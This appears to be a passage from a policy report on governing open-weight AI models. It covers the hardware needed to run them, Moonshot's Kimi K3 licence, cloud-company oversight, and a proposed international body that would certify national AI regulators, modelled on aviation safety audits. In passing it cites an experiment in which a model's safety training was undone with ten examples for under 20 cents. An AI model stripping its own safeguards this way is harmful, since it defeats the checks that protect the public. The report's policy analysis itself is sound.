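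A hosting site would be more useful for screening models before they are first uploaded. It could hold back a very large new model until reviewers had tested it, so that authorities could apply the law before any copies had spread. American hosts could apply this to models from Amazon or Meta, and to those from Chinese developers that want to reach Hugging Face's users. A developer that objected could publish on the Chinese site ModelScope instead, so the delay would be effective only if China imposed a similar duty.

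### The memory a model needs

A user who has the weights still needs a computer with enough memory to hold them. The amount is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Users can often round the parameters to 4 bits with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter or a half of the original.

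| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Minimum hardware to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 gigabytes | Five accelerators with 192 gigabytes each |
| A medium-sized model | 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One accelerator with 80 gigabytes |
| A small model | 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | One good consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes |
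| A very small model | 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |

These are minimums, since the computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. The minimum for Kimi K3 is slightly too low even without that, because the published files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026) and eight 192-gigabyte accelerators hold only 1.536 terabytes. In practice a company would use more than eight of these, or a server with eight newer 288-gigabyte accelerators.

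Few people own such a machine, but many can rent one. At an assumed $5 an hour for each accelerator, a server with eight would cost $40 an hour, or $6,720 for a week. That price keeps out casual users, but not a criminal gang that expects to extort millions. For those who can afford it, it matters whether the cloud company knows who they are and what they are doing.

Users can run the 30-billion-parameter model without a cloud company. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on a home computer. Developers increasingly supply the compressed files themselves, as Alibaba did with its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026. After the download, the user has no supplier that a government could order to cut them off.

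Today's best open-weight models are so large that most people who might misuse them for something dangerous need a cloud company to run them. Governments can rely on that for perhaps another year or two, because small models are improving. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. If that pattern held, home computers would reach Kimi K3's benchmark scores by about the middle of 2027. Matching its usefulness would probably take longer, since small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

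Prices in data centres have fallen quickly as well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Hardware will still limit how much one person can do. A single card can run one agent, or a few slowly, but an attacker who wants thousands of agents probing networks at once needs a data centre or many stolen machines. Controls on large-scale computing therefore remain useful against cyberattacks and mass fraud, where harm grows with the number of copies running, even if everyone has the weights. Such controls do little where one good answer is enough, such as a missing step in making a pathogen.

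### The licence for Kimi K3

Most businesses do not want to run a 1.56-terabyte model themselves, so they pay for API access to a copy run by a cloud company. The American companies Fireworks AI and Together AI host Kimi models this way, according to Sacra, a company research site.

Moonshot AI wrote its Kimi K3 licence to get a share of this business. Under its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, very large users only had to display the model's name. The K3 licence requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if the company runs a "Model as a Service" business and it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. The licence defines "Model as a Service" as giving other people access to the model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data.

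The $20 million threshold includes revenue from everything the group sells, so Amazon would need an agreement even if it had only one K3 customer. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already pass it.

Moonshot cannot see who has downloaded K3, but it can easily see which large cloud companies offer it, because they advertise it. These companies also have lawyers, and assets and reputations to protect. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* relays a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. All three chose to talk, although they could have downloaded the file without asking. They could even have disputed the licence, because it is untested whether copyright protects model weights.

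Early talks are modest evidence, and the cloud companies may also want technical help or early access to the next model. Still, the talks fit what happened with shipping and banking. A private party can get large companies to negotiate even with no power to punish them, because they serve customers openly and expect to be in business for years. A government should find this easier, since it can fine them.

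Cloud companies that serve a model can also control how their customers use it, which the developer can no longer do for downloaded copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to a host, including monitoring use, limiting the number of requests, updating safeguards and cutting off a customer. If someone found that K3 helped with a dangerous kind of attack, Microsoft could add a filter for all its customers using the model that same day.

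The licence also exempts internal use, products that embed the model only in particular features, and companies that only relay requests to someone else's servers. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studies an online forum for people who run models themselves. Forum members say that such commercial limits hardly matter to individuals or typical businesses, because they will never earn enough to reach them.

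A customer can also rent bare machines and load the weights itself. The cloud company knows who pays and how much computing the customer uses, but usually not which model is running. A rule for hosted models would not cover this customer unless it also required checks on customers who rent large amounts of hardware. Even then, customers could move their work to countries without such checks.

K3's licence could unintentionally make American sanctions more effective. The US Treasury secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot. If Americans could not deal with the company, large American clouds could not sign the agreement the licence requires, and they would have to drop K3 or breach the licence. Blacklisting DeepSeek would restrict them less, because R1's MIT licence lets anyone host the model without dealing with DeepSeek. Blacklisting Moonshot would not affect clouds in China or people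 who run K3 on their own machines.

### Businesses that build on the model

Governments can use contracts, liability and product rules to reach a business that builds an open-weight model into its product. The hard part, as the House chairs warned, is finding out which model the business uses. Officials depend on records or on an employee who speaks up to learn this.

Free weights also help Chinese companies sell other things. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy with Huawei's in telecoms. In this account, the company gives the weights away and sells the technology around them, which customers come to depend on. Regulators can use that dependence. A manufacturer that buys Alibaba's cloud service and support along with Qwen has a contract, invoices and a supplier that a ban would affect, while one that downloads Qwen and hires its own engineers has none of these.

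Checks on businesses and cloud companies therefore cover a large part of ordinary use, including most careless use. They could get a faulty or insecure model out of hospitals and banks fairly quickly. They would miss a hostile government or a competent criminal, because neither would buy the model from a company that keeps records.

### The case against restriction

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, people will keep using AI, but where nobody can supervise it. He expects more unofficial use, more dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a shift to providers outside Western regulation.

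The evidence for the prediction is weaker than the argument for it. Gomes cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using public AI services, such as chatbots, that their employers had banned. The survey shows that people ignore inconvenient rules at work, but not that a release rule would make anyone's use of AI more dangerous.

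Gomes also cites the $160 million smuggling case. The chips in that case were worth about 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which exceeded $70 billion in roughly the same months. Other smugglers presumably were not caught, so the true share could be many times higher. Even then, the controls could still be keeping most chips from the buyers they target.

His argument is stronger for countries that cannot train models of their own. A university in a country with no suitable cloud region can download a small open-weight model and adapt it to a local language. If a rule meant for someone else cuts off its access to new models, the university has to send its data to a foreign company or use an old copy with known flaws.

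Gomes therefore wants governments to leave weights open and supervise the hardware. One proposal, FlexHEG, would equip AI chips with a secure device that could check whether a workload complies with agreed rules. The chips could then report large training runs, or block jobs above a set size unless the operator had identified itself. Such hardware could apply a rule in data centres even where the government has no interest in enforcing it.

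He acknowledges that existing chips lack these devices, and that monitoring them raises problems for civil liberties. The larger difficulty is that a device designed to detect large workloads would not detect somebody removing the safeguards from a model they already have. He himself cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Hardware monitoring could still help to detect somebody training a new leading model, or running thousands of copies of an existing one.

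Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that miss their aims and turning to the firms that provide access to models, which it considers often best placed to act. Khawam would keep some export controls. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because chip controls delay future models while cloud companies supervise the use of existing ones. Neither measure can replace a decision made before release or reach people who run small models at home.

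## The proposal to certify countries for AI oversight

The government of the country where a developer works is usually best placed to stop it from publishing weights, so other countries have to give that government a reason to act. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to do this. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to set minimum standards for AI oversight and certify the countries that meet them. Members would restrict trade with uncertified countries.

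### Certifying governments

The IAIO would assess governments and leave national regulators to oversee companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which each country licenses AI companies above a certain size, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1, trained with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have needed a licence.

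The proposal does not explicitly ban open-weight models, but national regulators would have to require security measures against unauthorised copying of weights and prohibited fine-tuning. A developer who publishes the weights cannot prevent either, so a strict regulator could hardly approve the open release of a model above the threshold.

Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators partly because international inspectors inside a leading laboratory might learn its training methods and pass them on. A small country that cannot afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

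Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would sell AI inputs such as advanced chips only to certified ones. The organisation could also require countries to write these trade bans into their own law to be certified. Countries often fail to punish rule-breakers because each would rather let the others bear the cost, but if the bans were already law in every member country, members would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that the agreement could weaken or end if a few key markets left.

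They borrow from three existing bodies, which all leave punishment to others.

| Body | What it assesses | Who acts on the result | What a country can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Maritime Organization | Governments' compliance with shipping rules | Port states | Easy entry for its ships |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Governments' oversight of aviation safety | Other countries' aviation regulators | Air routes |
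| Financial Action Task Force | Laws against money laundering, and their results | Banks and governments | Bank accounts abroad and foreign capital |
| Proposed IAIO | Governments' oversight of AI | Customs and export-control officials | Export markets and chips |

Trager and colleagues cite civil aviation as evidence that such schemes work, noting that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Most of that improvement must have come from other causes, such as better aircraft and navigation, because ICAO's regular audits of governments began only in 1999. They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those tied to trade or finance did best. That supports using trade restrictions as the sanction, though governments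 may attach trade rules mainly to agreements they already want to keep.

### How aviation ratings work

ICAO, a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government applies them. Its auditors look at a country's aviation laws, how it licenses pilots and airlines, and whether officials fix the problems they find. ICAO publishes the results and can declare a "significant safety concern" if a government seems unable to oversee its airlines or airports. It cannot ground aircraft, but it can arrange help for the government. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries trained officials there, and the country resolved the concern.

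National regulators impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its own assessment programme in 1992, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022). The programme covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flight codes with American airlines. AviTrader (2023) notes that the FAA judges countries by ICAO's standards, not by American regulations. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 1 if its oversight meets those standards and in Category 2 if it does not.

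Governments accept these inspections because their airlines want American routes. Kazakhstan went through a five-day audit in 2026 as a step towards flights by Air Astana (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*). A poor rating, like a FATF listing, affects the whole country, so even careful airlines have a reason to lobby for better government inspectors.

### Mexico's lost rating

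On May 25, 2021, the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*. U.S. airlines also had to stop selling seats under their own names on flights operated by Mexican airlines, which hurt Aeromexico's partnership with Delta.

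OPSGROUP, an association for people who plan and operate flights, expected a "big financial impact" on top of the pandemic. Mexican airlines mostly lost growth, since they could not add flights as travel recovered, while their American competitors could. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Mexican airline had planned ten new routes that would each have earned $3 million a year. It would have lost about $69 million in the nearly 28 months before Mexico regained its rating on September 14, 2023. Hiring 100 more government inspectors at $40,000 each would have cost $4 million a year.

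Mexico's government had at first promised to recover the rating within four months, according to Mexico News Daily. When Mexico regained it, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador credited the country's compliance with the safety requirements but also called the decision a sign of very good relations with the United States. His remark is not evidence of favouritism, but a country that loses a rating may well suspect that diplomacy played a part.

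The improvement may not have lasted. The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reports that, after a new audit, the United States gave Mexico until December to fix 21 shortcomings or risk another freeze on new flights. To avoid a second downgrade, Mexico has given its aviation authority more money and 100 new staff, according to *FAA-Herabstufung*, an article on the German site airliners.de. The threat of a penalty therefore still influences the Mexican government five years after the first downgrade.

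### A release from an uncertified country

A hypothetical country, Arcadia, has no AI licensing law. A laboratory there trains a model on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, using about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, and the laboratory publishes the weights.

The IAIO would refuse to certify Arcadia, or withdraw its certificate, and members would stop selling advanced chips to Arcadia. That would make the laboratory's next model harder to train, but the laboratory would keep its 2,000 chips and people everywhere would still have the published model.

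The ban on goods is harder to apply. Suppose a German company uses the model to help design a pump and ships it to the United States. Trager and colleagues want importers to require that any AI involved in developing a product come from a certified country, so the pump would be barred even though Germany is certified. But a customs officer cannot tell from the pump which model the company used, and would have to rely on the manufacturer's word. Some oil traders lied when they gave similar assurances under the price cap on Russian crude.

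Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, where every company that handles the wood keeps records and trades only with other certified companies. They add that technical standards now exist for recording where a digital file came from. These methods suit a supplier who wants to prove a product's origin, but not a company hiding its use of a banned model.

They also suggest that regulators could rely on one another's oversight. American customs would then assume that German regulators had checked the pump maker, but the German regulators would have the same difficulty finding out which models companies use.

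Customs officers could more easily apply a cruder rule barring software and AI-equipped devices from Arcadian companies, because they already ask where goods come from. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Arcadia sells members $5 billion of these products a year and that losing the market would cost its economy a fifth of that, or $1 billion. If the laboratory brings in $50 million a year, the government should agree to license it. If Arcadia sells members just $100 million of these products, the loss is $20 million, and it gains by leaving the laboratory unlicensed. The sanction is weakest against small countries with little to export, the kind that might choose to become havens.

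A free download has no price and does not go through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether international trade law covers AI at all. A member could settle part of the question in its own law by treating a free download as supply, as the European Commission's guidelines do. It could then order hosting sites within its jurisdiction to remove Arcadia's model, though copies would remain elsewhere.

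If trade law does apply, members might have to show that their bans are necessary. World Trade Organization panels consider how important a measure's aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect their controls to pass if they reduce the risks effectively. That condition is hard to meet for a model that is already public, because turning away German pumps would do almost nothing to keep the weights from attackers. Members could instead rely on the treaties' exception for essential security interests.

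The scheme could do more before a release than after one, because a government that feared losing its certificate might require its laboratories to submit their models for testing and forbid publication of the most dangerous ones.

### Barring a major power

If China were the uncertified country instead of Arcadia, members that refused goods made with its AI would hurt their own consumers and factories, and China could retaliate. China exports more than $3.5 trillion of goods a year, and a growing share of them will have been designed or made using Chinese AI. If the United States were uncertified, members could hardly threaten to withhold chips that American companies design. The FATF, which requires much less of its members, has never listed China or any G7 country.

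Aviation has a somewhat better record with large countries. In January 2014 the FAA took away the Category 1 rating India had held since 1997, according to ATW's *FAA downgrades Indian aviation safety oversight to Category 2*. India regained the rating the following year and still had it in November 2026, when EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) reported that another American review was due. The FAA also downgraded Russia in April 2022, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*, but that decision was easier because the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines.

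The FAA could downgrade India with little loss to Americans because existing flights continued. Members of the AI scheme could similarly stop approving new AI services from an uncertified country while leaving current trade alone. This milder version would put less pressure on the country, but the threat might be more credible because members would lose less by carrying it out.

Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. To keep these powers involved, they suggest reserving seats on the board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They also note that the major powers share an interest in stopping smaller groups from threatening them, for instance with open-weight models.

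Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that their plan could begin with a few major players. The choice of members matters a great deal because a group without China would leave out the developers of the best open-weight models, and one without the United States would have much less control over chips.

### No common standard for release

ICAO's auditors can check a country against detailed rules that governments have already agreed on. Inspectors of AI oversight would have no equivalent rules on releasing model weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reviewed policy in the EU, the United States, China, Britain and international forums. Their paper, *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer may release an advanced model's weights.

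They illustrate the gap with two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But DeepSeek did not have to meet Anthropic's standard or any shared one.

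Özcan and colleagues propose to match the degree of access to the evidence of safety:

- Anyone could still download most models.
- If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets people who want its medical data.
- Other researchers could use a model in a controlled environment without getting a copy of the weights.
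- Some future models might be too dangerous for any open release.

In the second tier, one dishonest or careless researcher can make the weights public, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed. Controlled environments avoid this problem, but someone has to pay for the computers and supervise their use.

The thresholds do not exist yet. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to develop them together, because formal international standards take too long. Even specialists would find it hard to agree on them. Two reports on AI and biology, from the US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation, concluded that people still needed considerable expertise to make a biological weapon with AI. But the reports studied different kinds of AI and differed widely on how urgent the danger was. Inspectors could more easily check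 whether a government requires testing before release than whether it has set the right threshold.

### Talks in Shanghai, Washington and Beijing

Governments have moved towards cooperating on AI in general, but not towards certifying countries. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public without setting conditions for advanced models. The United States and Britain did not sign.

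On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and places the organisation outside the UN system. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no inspections or trade penalties. WAICO could give countries without leading laboratories more of a voice, which Trager and colleagues also wanted. To become anything like the IAIO, it would need an agreed standard, inspectors and members willing to refuse trade.

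China and the United States also agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses, which is a much smaller aim than a joint rule.

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during their trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). They agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). On November 11 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026),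 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way.

Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations brings in officials who deal with tariffs and export controls, the kinds of measures a certification scheme would need. It also lets either side trade a promise on AI safety for a concession on something else. By early December neither government had announced an agreement on releasing model weights.
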